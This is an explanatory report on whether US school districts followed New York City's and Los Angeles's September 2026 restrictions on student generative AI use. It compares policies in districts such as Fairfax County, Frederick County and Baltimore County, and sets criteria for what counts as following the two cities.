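# Whether other US school districts follow New York City and Los Angeles in restricting student AI use

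## What did New York City and Los Angeles restrict in September 2026?

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced limits on student use of generative AI, software such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini that produces text, images or other content from a prompt. New York City suspended student use through 8th grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14, for one school year. Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) confirmed that it had already blocked such tools for all students on district devices. Klein (2026) covered both decisions in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, an article for Education Week, a trade newspaper for American schools. The headline ended with a question about whether other districts would follow.

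### Who decides what students may use

Roughly 13,000 local school districts run the public schools in the United States, and no national authority decides which software their students may use. In most districts, voters elect a school board, which sets policy and hires a superintendent to carry it out. The superintendent's staff handle daily business, including which websites district laptops can reach. A rule about AI can therefore come from the board, after it votes in public, or from administrators without a vote. Los Angeles has an elected board of seven members.

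Under New York City's system of mayoral control, the mayor appoints the chancellor, who does a superintendent's job, and most members of the Panel for Educational Policy, which fills the role an elected school board has elsewhere. The City Council can hold hearings and write letters, but it does not run the schools. Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Chancellor Kamar Samuels could therefore announce an AI policy at a press conference eight days before the start of term without first having to persuade an elected school board.

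A state legislature can require every district in the state to act, and many have done so with phones. Education Week (2026) reported in April that districts in at least 37 states and the District of Columbia must restrict student cellphones. On AI, the states have mostly given advice. The Associated Press, in *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026), reported that at least 37 states have official guidance that schools can use as a blueprint, which is much weaker than a mandate. State law can also cover only part of the issue. As New York City Public Schools explains in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, every vendor in New York must sign an agreement about how it handles student data. The city decided for itself whether a nine-year-old should use the vendor's chatbot.

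Press accounts use "ban", "pause" and "moratorium" almost interchangeably, but the differences matter. A ban prohibits student use with no stated end date. A moratorium suspends it for a stated period, after which the district has to decide again. Both are restrictions, as is a grade limit that excludes only younger students. An approved-tools policy is milder and lets students use AI products that the district has vetted, usually with a teacher's permission. All of these rules concern student-facing AI, which students use themselves, rather than AI that teachers or administrators use. Embedded AI is harder to classify because the generative features are inside a product that a school bought or uses for some other purpose, such as a reading program. Google's search engine has two such features, the AI summaries that answer a query in prose and AI Mode, a chatbot-style search.

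### New York City's moratorium

New York's moratorium covers the 2026-27 school year and every grade from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through 8th. The NYC Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), said it affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of enrollment. It applies to all software with student-facing generative AI, including chatbots and AI embedded in other products. The city committed to turning off the AI in about 38 products already in its schools and dropping any product whose AI it could not turn off.

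New York City Public Schools restricts only generative AI, which it describes as AI that creates new content in response to a user's instructions. A program that only predicts which math exercise a child should try next would presumably still be allowed. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reported in *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) that officials had not made clear how they would judge whether a product was sufficiently free of AI.

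Students with disabilities keep any assistive technology that their individualized education program (IEP) or 504 plan provides. American schools use these two documents to record the support they owe a disabled student, and the department acknowledges that the law requires it to supply the technology regardless of its AI policy. English learners also keep the tools they need. When reporters asked for examples at the press conference, the mayor's education adviser, Ailish Brady, cited eye-tracking software that lets students with severe cerebral palsy type, and an app that translates between teachers and families (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). The first was really an example of an exemption from the screen-time limits, since eye-tracking need not involve generative AI. Neither example makes clear whether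 the exemption would cover, for example, a chatbot that rewrites a text in simpler English.

The department's written exceptions to the AI rule in the lower grades are narrower than some accounts suggest, and concern disability and language. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026), by the civic-technology group BetaNYC, lists e-books, coding software and some student assessments among the exemptions, and Chalkbeat likewise lists required reading and math assessments as exempt from the ban. In the written policy, those items are exceptions to the limits on screen time.

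New York City bans companion chatbots, which offer emotional support or simulated friendship, in every grade, with no exceptions for pilots or supervised use. BetaNYC points out that the city's announcement covered this ban in one sentence and gave no reasons for it.

High school students otherwise get a small and closely managed ration of AI. All of them must take two 45-minute literacy modules a year, on how AI works, its biases and risks, data privacy, and its effect on careers. Those in career and technical courses may use the AI tools that the coursework requires, with a teacher supervising. Beyond that there are five pilots, each built on one product:

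- Quill, for close reading and the use of evidence in English classes, at 15 minutes a week.
- Edia, which coaches students through math problems step by step, at 20 minutes a week and never for homework.
- Brisk Teaching, for guided practice on texts or videos that the teacher has chosen.
- Playlab, where students work with applications made for a particular assignment and examine the output for bias, for no more than two assignments per marking period.
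- Intel AI-Ready Schools, a semester-long project on a community problem, at one class period a week.

The published limits for Brisk are inconsistent. The Mayor's Office gave a limit of 10 to 20 minutes once or twice a week. The department's page lists both 20 to 40 minutes a week and 10 to 15 minutes once or twice a week in the same row, though the second limit allows at most 30 minutes a week. Mamdani told reporters that no student would spend more than 45 minutes a week on a pilot and that none of the five products is a chatbot.

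Each high school may run the pilots in at most five classes, and each student may join only one. The pilots may include at most 50,000 students in general education classes overall. The Mayor's Office described that limit as about 5% of public-school students. Chalkbeat calculated it as roughly 17% of high school students, which is the more useful figure because younger students aren't eligible.

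The same package included screen-time rules, which are separate from the AI rules. Through 2nd grade, children may not use an individual computer or tablet in class, though a teacher may still use a screen with the whole group. The city recommends no more than 30 minutes of individual screen use a day for grades 3 to 5 and no more than 45 minutes for grades 6 to 8. High schools have no such limit. Only the rule for the youngest children is a prohibition. Kelly Clancy, who leads the group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, complained to Klein that the rest were "easily ignored recommendations."

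Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, translate material and draft messages, but not to grade, monitor behavior, or decide a student's placement, promotion or graduation.

Chalkbeat found no clear enforcement mechanism. Mamdani said the city trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the rules. Officials also added an extra central review for software purchases under $25,000. The policy does little about students who use ChatGPT at home to write essays. When a reporter raised this, Samuels spoke of supporting teachers and talking to parents.

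Advocates had wanted a two-year moratorium in all grades. Mamdani defended the shorter term, saying it was long enough to evaluate the policy and that the city would extend or amend it depending on the results. The new Technology in Schools Coalition is to deliver recommendations in April 2027. Its members are students, parents, educators, union representatives, elected officials and outside experts.

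### The draft of March 2026

Less than six months earlier, the same chancellor had issued far looser guidance. On 24 March, New York City Public Schools (2026) released a first version of its AI guidance, which sorted uses by traffic-light color. Red uses were prohibited and included grading, counseling, behavioral monitoring and writing IEPs. The department recommended AI for brainstorming, scheduling and first drafts of non-sensitive messages. *NYC schools get AI guidance using red light green light model* (Gould, 2026) listed translation as a green use and research as a yellow one, meaning staff should take care.

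Nearly all of this concerned adults. Chalkbeat noted in *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026) that student use got little attention and a yellow light. In practice, yellow left the decision to individual teachers. The department said it had developed the draft with partners including a data-privacy working group attached to the Panel for Educational Policy. BetaNYC says that the working group had no chance to comment before the release, and that an advisory council that included Google and OpenAI had informed the text.

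The department received more than 6,000 public comments by the 8 May deadline, 48% from educators and 42% from parents. At a public event on 26 May, Samuels conceded that "we missed the mark". He said he had first taken the public mood for fear of the technology but had come to see it as anger, tied to distrust of institutions and of the companies that sell to schools. In June, GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reported that 29 of the council's 51 members had signed a letter criticizing the guidance over parent and teacher engagement and student privacy.

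The department had promised final guidance that month. Chalkbeat reported that the department postponed it and signaled that it was considering stricter limits for young students. In July, the chancellor asked schools to stop buying software until the guidance was final, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026).

The September policy replaced the March draft's treatment of students but kept its rules for teachers. Samuels told reporters on 2 September that the guidance for teachers "stands where we were in March".

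### The block in Los Angeles

Los Angeles reached a broader restriction by a more unusual route. Under the district's earlier policy, students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools with school supervision after completing a lesson in "digital citizenship" and reviewing the rules on responsible use. In June 2026 the board voted unanimously to limit screen time. The district said in *L.A. Unified Board Approves Board Member Nick Melvoin's Resolution* that the measure would remove devices from the youngest learners and order a public review of classroom technology contracts. The measure created a Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee to study student AI use but set no limits on it. LAist, a local public-radio newsroom, reported that parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens asked the board for a moratorium in the meantime.

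At the committee's first meeting, on 2 September, LAUSD's chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, and its head of technology told board members that students could no longer access generative AI on district devices. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that senior administrators had imposed the block on their own authority, in the spirit of complying with the June vote on screen time. Shortly before the meeting, Dale, in *How will LAUSD students use AI?*, had still described the 13-and-over rule as current policy, although it no longer applied.

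Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had assumed that last year's policy still applied. Nick Melvoin, the board member behind the screen-time resolution, did not object to the block but was uneasy that it "didn't really come from the board", and he urged staff to publicize it. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium learned that one was already in place. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* describes them editing their prepared comments at the podium, including one who began by "asking" the district to act and corrected herself to "thanking".

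The block applies to district laptops and tablets used by an estimated 378,000 students in all grades. The two reporters differ on how much it affects personal devices. Dale reports that the software blocks AI whenever a student signs in to a district profile, even on a personal device. Blume reports only that the district can track such use, citing the interim chief information officer. In both versions, the system does not cover a student using a personal account on a personal phone, and Sadaqatmal said the district had no policy yet for devices it does not own. Teachers may still use AI on district devices. Neither reporter mentions an exception for students with disabilities or English learners, although federal disability law applies to both Los Angeles and New York.

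Administrators told the committee that the block would last until further notice. Later that day, the district told K-12 Dive, a trade news site, that the restriction would last for the 2026-27 school year while the district reviews instructional use and safeguards, which would make it a moratorium.

The committee includes three of the board's seven members and has meetings scheduled through 7 April 2027. It must recommend guardrails and procedures for students' future use of AI by the end of the school year, and the full board could then vote on them. Gonez, who largely agreed with the new limits, told Dale she did not necessarily expect the pause to last forever.

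### The two policies compared

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 2-K through 8th; limited use in high school | All |
| Devices | Any software that schools use with students | District laptops and tablets; some effect on personal devices through district accounts |
| Duration | 2026-27 school year, with the option to extend | 2026-27 school year, while the board's committee works on a policy |
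| Exceptions | Assistive technology and tools for English learners; career courses and five pilots in high school; teachers | Teachers; no student exceptions reported |
| Who decided | Mayor and chancellor | Senior administrators, without a board vote |

The Mayor's Office called New York's moratorium the broadest in the nation. That is correct by number of students, but within hours it was no longer correct by grade, because a 10th grader in the Bronx may use Quill for 15 minutes a week while a 10th grader in Los Angeles cannot open any generative AI on a school laptop. New York's rule goes further on embedded AI, which it expressly covers. Los Angeles officials described a filter that blocks websites and apps categorized as AI tools, but it is less clear how the district treats an AI feature inside a reading program.

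No elected school board voted for the restriction in either city. This makes both cities unusual models for the typical district, which would normally bring a lasting policy before its board in public session.

### What would count as following

Klein calls New York a bellwether for how districts react to AI. The city's size and record are both part of the reason. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks soon after its release, then reversed course and set up an AI policy office while many other districts were also trying to use the technology. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise and once led the Chicago schools, told K-12 Dive that the largest systems had long been a "beacon" for others. He meant this as a warning because he thinks both cities are now asking the wrong questions.

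A district can be a bellwether just by moving early, though, even if no other district copies it. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, recalls that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland blocked ChatGPT soon after New York City and Los Angeles did. They may have been imitating the larger districts, but it is just as plausible that several districts reacted separately to the same alarming new product. Los Angeles had blocked it a month before New York. Imitation is even harder to identify in autumn 2026, because parents in many places were already pressing for limits and districts and states were already restricting screens, so some school boards would have acted on AI that year whatever Mamdani announced.

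A district therefore counts as following New York City or Los Angeles only if its decision meets three conditions:

1. **Later in time.** The district adopted its restriction after 2 September 2026. A policy that merely took effect after that date, on an earlier vote, does not qualify.
2. **Comparable in scope.** The restriction takes generative AI out of students' hands across a whole span of grades, whether as a ban, a moratorium or a grade limit. Blocking a single chatbot falls short, and so does an approved-tools policy.
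3. **The two cities in view.** Some evidence shows that the school board, or whoever else made the decision, had New York or Los Angeles in mind: a resolution that names them, a staff memo, a remark at the meeting. A reporter's sentence that a district "joins" the two cities is evidence about the reporter.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, and meeting it does not prove cause, because a board can cite New York to support something it already intended to do. Without this condition, though, every restriction adopted that autumn would look like a response to 2 September. Los Angeles shows why that would be misleading. Its restriction became public on the same day as New York's and covers more grades, but the block was already running when the committee met, and administrators attributed it to their own board's vote in June.

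## Which districts had already restricted student AI?

Los Angeles and New York City had each blocked ChatGPT once before, and each was backing away from the block within nine months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Los Angeles blocked it that December to "protect academic honesty" while staff assessed the risks and benefits, a district spokesperson said in Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. New York City blocked it in January 2023. Officials there objected that quick answers do not build critical thinking, and they doubted that the content was safe or accurate.

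New York City's ban on ChatGPT was partial, since schools could request access for staff or students. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, Banks (2023), then the city's schools chancellor, explained that ChatGPT had been put on the same restricted list as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox.

### The first blocks and their reversal

Seattle, Oakland and Baltimore County, Maryland, also blocked ChatGPT that winter over cheating and plagiarism, according to Medill on the Hill's *Worries about plagiarism and ChatGPT may be overblown, experts say* (2023). (Some accounts shorten Baltimore County to "Baltimore", but Baltimore City is a separate district.) Chicago, Philadelphia and Orange County, Florida, left ChatGPT open.

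Klein's *180 Degree Turn* (2023) credited New York's ban with "spurring other districts to follow suit", but Montgomery County, Maryland, probably did not copy New York. A spokeswoman said in WTOP's *DC region schools ban AI tool ChatGPT* (2023) that the county's block was in place by 3 January, the same date that BestColleges' *These Schools and Colleges Have Banned Chat GPT and Similar AI Tools* gives for New York's.

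The blocks were easy to get around. The principal of a Catholic high school in Maryland told WTOP about a student whose school laptop could not open ChatGPT. The student put a phone on the next chair and typed the chatbot's answers into the laptop.

New York reversed course in May 2023. Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear and risk" had overlooked the technology's potential and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. City staff had talked to technology companies, but his main example was a Queens middle school where students asked ChatGPT questions and checked its answers. Teachers there used AI to plan lessons and grade papers, though the city now prohibits using it for grading. *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023) noted that the district had not made clear whether any restriction would remain.

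In Los Angeles, Superintendent Alberto Carvalho made an argument about fairness that August, saying that children with their own devices and unfiltered internet at home already benefited from these tools, while students who relied on district equipment could not use them. PYMNTS's *Educators Rethink ChatGPT's Place in the Classroom* relayed his remarks from The New York Times and reported that Milwaukee still had a block. Seattle had also given students access to AI tools by 2025, according to GeekWire's *The next chapter for AI in schools*.

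The 2026 restrictions differ from these in scope and motive. In 2023 most districts were blocking one website because students might cheat with it. By 2026 companies had built generative AI into search engines, design programs and reading software, so removing it meant reviewing a district's contracts as well as its web filter. Officials and parents had also begun to worry about attention, mental health, children's data and vendors' motives. The politics also changed. Banks could announce his reversal in an essay, whereas Mills Rodrigo expects organized opposition if either city tries to loosen its rules again.

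### Screen-time limits

Much of that opposition began with laptops. Schools had rushed to hand them out during the pandemic, and at the start of the 2021-22 school year, 96% of public schools reported giving devices to the students who needed them, according to *Techlash grows in education* (Gecker, 2026). By spring 2026, some districts were taking the devices back.

Baltimore City announced a limit of 15 to 20 minutes of classroom screen time a day for kindergarten through second grade, starting in the 2026-27 school year. Those children would also share laptops and tablets. Sonja Santelises, the district's chief executive, told The Baltimore Banner that schools had to protect children's attention spans and brain development, and that ignoring the problem would be "akin to neglect". Third graders would keep their own devices because Maryland tests them on computers.

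Other districts limited take-home devices for more mundane reasons. Fresno, California, was spending $4 million a year on repairing and replacing laptops. It told its 40,000 elementary students to return the ones they had taken home, partly to save money. Simi Valley, near Los Angeles, stopped sending devices home with younger students, citing repair bills, video games and "inappropriate Google searches".

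Los Angeles went furthest. In April its school board ordered staff to write a screen-time policy, and in June it approved the policy. K-12 Dive reported that the resolution required an itemized list of spending on devices and software. All six members who voted in June supported the policy. The seventh, board president Scott Schmerelson, recused himself because he owns Google stock, according to LAist's *New LAUSD screen time rules*.

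The June policy removed district devices through 1st grade and set screen-time limits for all other grades. The LA Local reports a limit of 20 minutes a day for 2nd and 3rd grade, including homework. PBS reports limits of six hours a week for middle school and ten for high school. K-12 Dive reported higher limits for the younger grades and middle school, but those figures may predate Nick Melvoin's amendment, which reduced several of the limits. The district expected to pay $1 million a year for software to track screen time and block content.

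The board was already thinking about AI. Kelly Gonez, who now chairs the AI committee, said in LAUSD's announcement of the April resolution that she looked forward to "continued conversations on artificial intelligence". A district that limits screen time has to choose which software students can spend it on, and chatbots are easy to cut. That helps explain how administrators could treat blocking AI as a way to carry out the screen-time vote, even though the vote set no limits on AI.

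Screen limits do not always lead to AI limits. Baltimore City and Fresno justified their screen limits without mentioning generative AI. The connection is clearest where one body took up both together, as the Fairfax County school board did in July and New York's officials did in September.

### Fairfax County, Virginia

Fairfax County, Virginia's largest school district, blocked ChatGPT on its devices in January 2023, saying it had not yet fully assessed whether the technology was suitable for minors. On 16 July 2026, nearly seven weeks before the announcements in New York and Los Angeles, its school board banned elementary students from using generative AI at all.

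The debate had run for months. According to FFXnow's *Fairfax County School Board approves restrictions on generative AI, digital devices*, one trigger was the district's decision the previous autumn to join an OpenAI pilot called ChatGPT for Teachers. "Our students should not be an ungoverned test case," said board member Mateo Dunne, who introduced the original motion. He argued that AI features were already running on school devices without a full accounting or a board policy.

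Dunne's motion would also have banned AI for secondary students. Some colleagues thought that was too broad, especially without a clear definition of the technology. Robyn Lady, the board's chair, said she could accept a ban through 8th grade but asked how a school could turn off Word's spelling and grammar checks. Others wanted to protect projects like an award-winning app that Robinson Secondary School students had built to analyze misinformation and bias in the news. Melanie Meren thought the amended version was too weak. She put Canva and Adobe, whose design software includes generative features, in the same category as ChatGPT because all three let students avoid the hard part of the work.

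The final version bans generative AI in elementary school and sets guardrails for older students. It is a ban rather than a moratorium because it stays in force until the board adopts a formal policy, and the board set no date for that.

FFXnow mentions a handful of narrow exceptions to the restrictions passed that evening, but it lists only those for devices. The board also took district tablets and laptops away from pre-kindergarten and kindergarten children, except those who use them for an IEP, a 504 plan, translation or multilingual support. It barred personal laptops, tablets, phones and smartwatches from schoolwork during the instructional day, except for students whose IEP or 504 plan provides for a device and, if the principal agrees, for specialized classes. FFXnow lists no similar exception to the AI ban, although federal disability law would still apply.

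The board gave Superintendent Michelle Reid several assignments:

- By 10 December 2026, report on whether students with a documented medical or developmental need could opt out of district laptops and tablets. The board split 6-3 on this, because opponents thought that existing procedures already covered it.
- In December, present a plan for a new kind of web filter, which the district will test at two elementary, two middle and two high schools.
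- By 14 January 2027, deliver an inventory of the generative AI on district laptops and tablets, using the staff's own definition of AI.
- Draw up a plan for storing devices when students are not using them.

Students can normally open any website that staff have not blocked, but the new filter uses an allow-list (FFXnow calls it a "whitelist"), which limits them to websites that staff have approved. Dunne said the district already owned the software and only had to change a setting. The allow-list would keep out newly launched chatbots, but it would not by itself block AI features inside approved websites. The inventory, due six months after the board banned generative AI in elementary schools, is meant to find those features.

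### Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington

Six days after the announcements in New York and Los Angeles, *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026), an article from the news service Stateline, reported that smaller districts in these five states had "taken similar steps". It did not name them. Local coverage suggests likely candidates in four of the states, though several of those districts had taken much narrower steps than New York or Los Angeles.

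Denver blocked students' access to ChatGPT in 2026, but this was closer to a choice of supplier than a restriction on AI. In *ChatGPT Student Access Blocked Effective Next Week*, a letter he sent as the district's chief information officer, Charles (2026) objected to ChatGPT's new group chats for up to 20 people and its planned adult content. In the same letter, he encouraged students to explore AI with Google's Gemini. The district has 89,000 students and had never explicitly approved ChatGPT for them, its deputy superintendent said in Chalkbeat's *Denver schools blocking students' access to ChatGPT over concerns about group chats* (2026).

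Boulder Valley, also in Colorado, blocked ChatGPT soon after for much the same reasons. Government Technology's *Boulder Valley Schools, Colo., Ban ChatGPT for Students* reported that students could still use MagicSchool, an AI product made for schools, with a teacher's guidance.

Littleton, near Denver, blocks district AI access from kindergarten through 8th grade and allows approved Google tools in high school, according to Axios' *AI tests metro schools' comfort zones* (13 August 2026). New York's limit is almost exactly the same. Douglas County, which neighbors Littleton, was planning to offer older students a certification in Gemini.

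Two Kansas districts have approved-tools policies but treat Gemini differently. Olathe, the stricter of the two, blocks Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for students but permits vetted classroom products that a teacher can oversee. The source for this, Citizen Portal's *Olathe district outlines AI rules* (2026), is a machine-written summary of a board meeting and carries a warning about errors. Salina approves Gemini even for elementary students but rejects ChatGPT and Claude, according to Salina311's *USD 305 outlines what classroom AI use is allowed* (2026).

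Katy, a Texas district near Houston, announced limits by grade in July. Students may not use generative AI through 6th grade. According to press coverage reproduced in *Katy ISD restricts generative AI for its students*, on the Texas blog Off the Kuff, 7th graders may use it only when a teacher directs them to, and 8th graders may use approved tools with permission. High school students also need a teacher's permission. But *Katy ISD sets new framework on artificial intelligence use in classrooms* (Miller, 2026) reports that the district said elementary schools would keep approved programs that use AI to support reading. Katy's limits apply to chat tools and still allow embedded AI that New York's moratorium would switch off.

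Seattle, which banned ChatGPT in 2023 and later relented, now restricts "several of the most common" generative AI tools through 5th grade. Seattle Public Schools' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains that some products' content filters and safety controls don't work well enough for the youngest children. The district has also tested teacher-managed AI in seven schools that enroll 36% of its students in grades 6 to 12, according to Citizen Portal's *District outlines AI literacy pilots and student-facing safeguards*, a machine-written summary.

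Minnesota is the hardest state to match. In Axios' *Minnesota schools embrace AI — cautiously* (2025), a school technology official recalled that a handful of districts around Minneapolis and St. Paul had banned generative AI about two years earlier, but said that "the tide really shifted" in the summer of 2024. Axios did not name the districts. If Sequeira meant those districts, their bans belong with the 2023 blocks that were later abandoned.

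| District | Closed to students | Still open to students |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | ChatGPT | Gemini, MagicSchool |
| Boulder Valley | ChatGPT | MagicSchool, with a teacher's guidance |
| Salina | ChatGPT, Claude and some other tools | Gemini, MagicSchool and other approved tools, including in elementary school |
| Olathe | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and similar tools | Vetted products with teacher oversight |
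| Seattle | Several common tools, through 5th grade | Teacher-managed pilots in grades 6-12 |
| Katy | Generative AI chat tools, through 6th grade | Reading programs with embedded AI; supervised use from 7th grade |
| Fairfax County | All generative AI in elementary school | Use within guardrails in secondary school |
| Littleton | District AI access, through 8th grade | Approved Google tools in high school |

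Before 2 September, Fairfax County and Littleton had ended student access to generative AI across a whole span of grades, and Katy had come close to doing so. If any of the three had waited until October, reporters would probably have described it as following New York.

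## Which districts have adopted restrictions since September?

Between 3 September and early December 2026, only Frederick County, Maryland, clearly adopted a restriction on the scale of New York's or Los Angeles's. On 7 October, it banned student use of AI in every grade. Baltimore County, also in Maryland, took a much smaller step in November, when it began phasing out Amira, an AI program that helps young children learn to read.

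| | Frederick County | Baltimore County |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | Under 50,000 | Over 100,000 |
| Date | 7 October 2026 | November 2026 (news report of 13 November) |
| Who decided | School board, 6-1 | School system |
| Grades | Pre-K through 12th | Elementary grades that used Amira |
| Tools covered | AI in general, including Gemini | Amira only |
| Duration | No stated end date | Phase-out |
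| Exceptions | AI literacy lessons; courses and activities that require AI; disability accommodations; uses that the superintendent approves | Not applicable |

There may be more restrictions than the table lists. The search covered national news and Maryland, which may be why both entries are Maryland districts. It did not individually check districts in Seattle, Denver, Boston, Philadelphia, San Francisco, Minneapolis or the suburbs of New York and Los Angeles, and any of them could have adopted restrictions that autumn. Even a thorough search would miss some restrictions, because administrators can block AI without announcing it, as they did in Los Angeles.

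Other districts were still debating restrictions. Anne Arundel County, Maryland, was holding community meetings in mid-November, according to *Ban it or embrace it?* (Calefati, 2026), and Chicago's school board candidates had split over a moratorium. On 1 December, The Banner's *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools* (2026) covered a campaign in Baltimore City.

Several more districts acted in 2026, but too early to be included in the table. The consultancy Whiteboard Advisors (2026) reported in a 24 June newsletter that San Diego had approved rules limiting students to district-approved AI apps from August. The rules also bar YouTube and "non-instructional gaming" on student laptops. Portland's board had voted unanimously to stop buying new generative AI software until staff listed what schools already used. Neither policy is comparable to New York's moratorium,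 because San Diego's allows approved tools and Portland's restricts purchasing. *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy* (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026) reports that Haddonfield, New Jersey, had barred AI for students from kindergarten through 2nd grade before New York acted.

In that discussion, recorded just after the two cities' announcements, Mills Rodrigo predicted that many districts would wait to see how the moratoriums went. Mills Rodrigo had looked at roughly the 25 largest districts and found most of them cautious. They were banning particular misuses and teaching students how AI works, but had not decided when students could use it. Mills Rodrigo thought they also did not want to repeat 2023 by announcing a ban they would have to take back.

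### How Frederick County reached a full ban

Frederick County, northwest of Washington, began the school year with a policy much like those in Denver and Salina. Middle and high school students could use Google's Gemini with a teacher's permission, and the district blocked other AI platforms on school devices. In July, Scott Murphy, the district's director of curriculum and instruction, saw no need to change its AI policy and said the district was considering Gemini, according to Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*.

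The rollout went badly. TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI, banning it across all grades* (2026) reports that one board member was frustrated that parents had received no warning. The member said people had used AI to bully students and make inappropriate images of them, and that it had given "bad advice from a mental health standpoint." Murphy defended the choice of Gemini, saying it was the only tool the district had evaluated and found to meet the state's safety and privacy standards.

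Teachers also could not disable Gemini on student devices, so they could refuse permission to use it but had no technical way to enforce the refusal. Education Week reported in September that, according to Google, district administrators can turn Gemini off at any time, but that does not help a teacher who wants it off for one class.

The complaint about notice also came up outside Frederick. Google had announced in June that it would open Gemini to all K-12 students, and argued that the announcement gave schools time to prepare. A new high school principal in Plymouth, Ohio, told Education Week that he had learned of the change from a news story and had heard nothing from Google or his district.

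By the end of September, Frederick's board had narrowed its options to a ban through 5th grade or a ban through 8th. Either would have left high school students with access to Gemini. *What other newspapers are saying* (2026), a column of reprints in Pennsylvania's Williamsport Sun-Gazette, includes the fullest account of what happened next, in an editorial that welcomed the outcome. Steven Blivess, the district's chief legal counsel, told the board that the school system's leaders recommended stopping at 5th grade. Most members seemed to prefer 8th, and Chad King Wilson Sr. made a motion for that option before the public comment period.

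Four teachers from Urbana High School then asked the board to ban AI in every grade, as did Alex Thomas, a graduate of the county's schools and a former student member of the board. The current student member, Thora Mintz, also said she would prefer a full ban, and according to the editorial, the tone of the meeting changed when she did. Jaime Brennan said she had always favored a full ban, and Colt Black wanted one too. After public comment, the board's president, Dean Rose, said he would not support Wilson's motion because it did not go far enough. Wilson withdrew it and proposed a ban for all grades, which passed 6-1. *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use* (Rajaee, 2026) confirms the vote count and the date.

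Another member, Janie Inglis Monier, agreed that the technology was moving too quickly and could shortcut students' learning. Rae Gallagher cast the only vote against, saying that the district already had guardrails around Gemini and that AI was useful as a study aid. She also worried that a ban in high school could leave students less prepared for college.

Many parents supported the ban because children can use AI as a crutch, TechSpot reported, while others shared Gallagher's concern about college. Justin Heid, president of the Frederick County Education Association, the teachers' association, said that several educators were going back to pencil and paper because they feared students would use AI to complete work on a computer. The Urbana teachers endorsed the ban, but TechSpot does not report whether the association did.

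The exceptions are broader than "full ban" suggests. Students may still use AI when an AI literacy lesson, a course or an extracurricular activity requires it. TechSpot also lists an exception for disability accommodations. The policy also permits any use that the superintendent and a designee approve. As written, this would let staff bring a tool back without another board vote, and the ban's strictness will depend heavily on how often they do so.

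The policy as described has no end date, so it is a ban rather than a moratorium. The Sun-Gazette nevertheless calls the decision a "pause" in its headline and supports it "at least for now" in the editorial.

### Did Frederick follow the two cities?

The vote came five weeks after the announcements in New York and Los Angeles and covers every grade, so Frederick easily meets the conditions on timing and scope. But neither TechSpot nor the editorial shows that the board had either city in mind. TechSpot mentions both cities, but only as the reporter's own background at the end of the article. None of the remarks that the two articles attribute to board members or staff refer to New York or Los Angeles.

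Frederick also had local reasons to act. Families and teachers were angry about a product new to their schools. A new Maryland law also required local school systems to have AI policies, and most probably had to comply during September, according to *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026), a post on Conduit Street, the blog of the state's association of counties. The board would therefore probably have discussed AI that month anyway. The July ban in Fairfax County, which is also in the Washington region, could have served as an example just as well as New York's moratorium.

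There is some circumstantial evidence that New York influenced Frederick's board. One of the board's two options in September stopped at 8th grade, as New York's moratorium does, although the district's leaders wanted to stop at 5th. But 8th grade is commonly the last year of middle school, and Littleton, Colorado, had chosen the same cutoff before New York did. Frederick's board then chose a ban covering all grades instead, as in Los Angeles, after local teachers and students had asked for one.

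The seven people who voted on Frederick's school AI ban in October 2026 had very likely heard about New York, but the reported evidence does not show that they modelled the policy on either city's, so Frederick does not count as following. A recording of the meeting or a staff memo that cited either city would change that.

### Baltimore County and Amira

Amira is an on-screen cartoon avatar that coaches children in reading aloud. The Banner described kindergartners at Westowne Elementary sounding out the letters of "sap", "gab" and "gap" before saying each word. Baltimore County officials said at the time that Amira was closing learning gaps and improving literacy at record speed. They said it gave children more one-on-one instruction, helped teachers find where students were struggling, and seemed especially promising for those whose first language was not English.

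The district had kept the program when it earlier reduced the number of devices available from pre-K through 2nd grade. A spokesperson told The Banner at the time that assignments on Amira would continue without disruption.

Some parents objected to Amira as one more reason to put small children in front of laptops. On 14 July, Manjul Holmes told the school board that she had taken her daughter out of the program the previous fall, The Banner reported. She said Amira was "priming our youngest learners to need screens." Her daughter had teared up when she learned she was leaving the program, because the school gave a trophy to whoever used Amira most. Holmes and her husband read to the girl instead, and Holmes now calls her a natural reader.

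By 13 November, Baltimore County was phasing out Amira, an AI reading bot. Griffith (2026), in *Baltimore County schools phase out AI reading bot*, reports that the decision came amid parents' calls for less screen time and that the program had once been credited with raising test scores. If screen time was also the district's own reason, the phase-out resembles Baltimore City's limits on classroom screens more than New York's moratorium.

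Baltimore County does not count as following either city. It acted after 2 September, but it removed only one product, Amira, which does not stop students from opening a chatbot. It is also unclear how much of Amira is generative AI. Amira listens to children read and catches their mistakes, which is mainly speech recognition, and New York's rule might not cover that.

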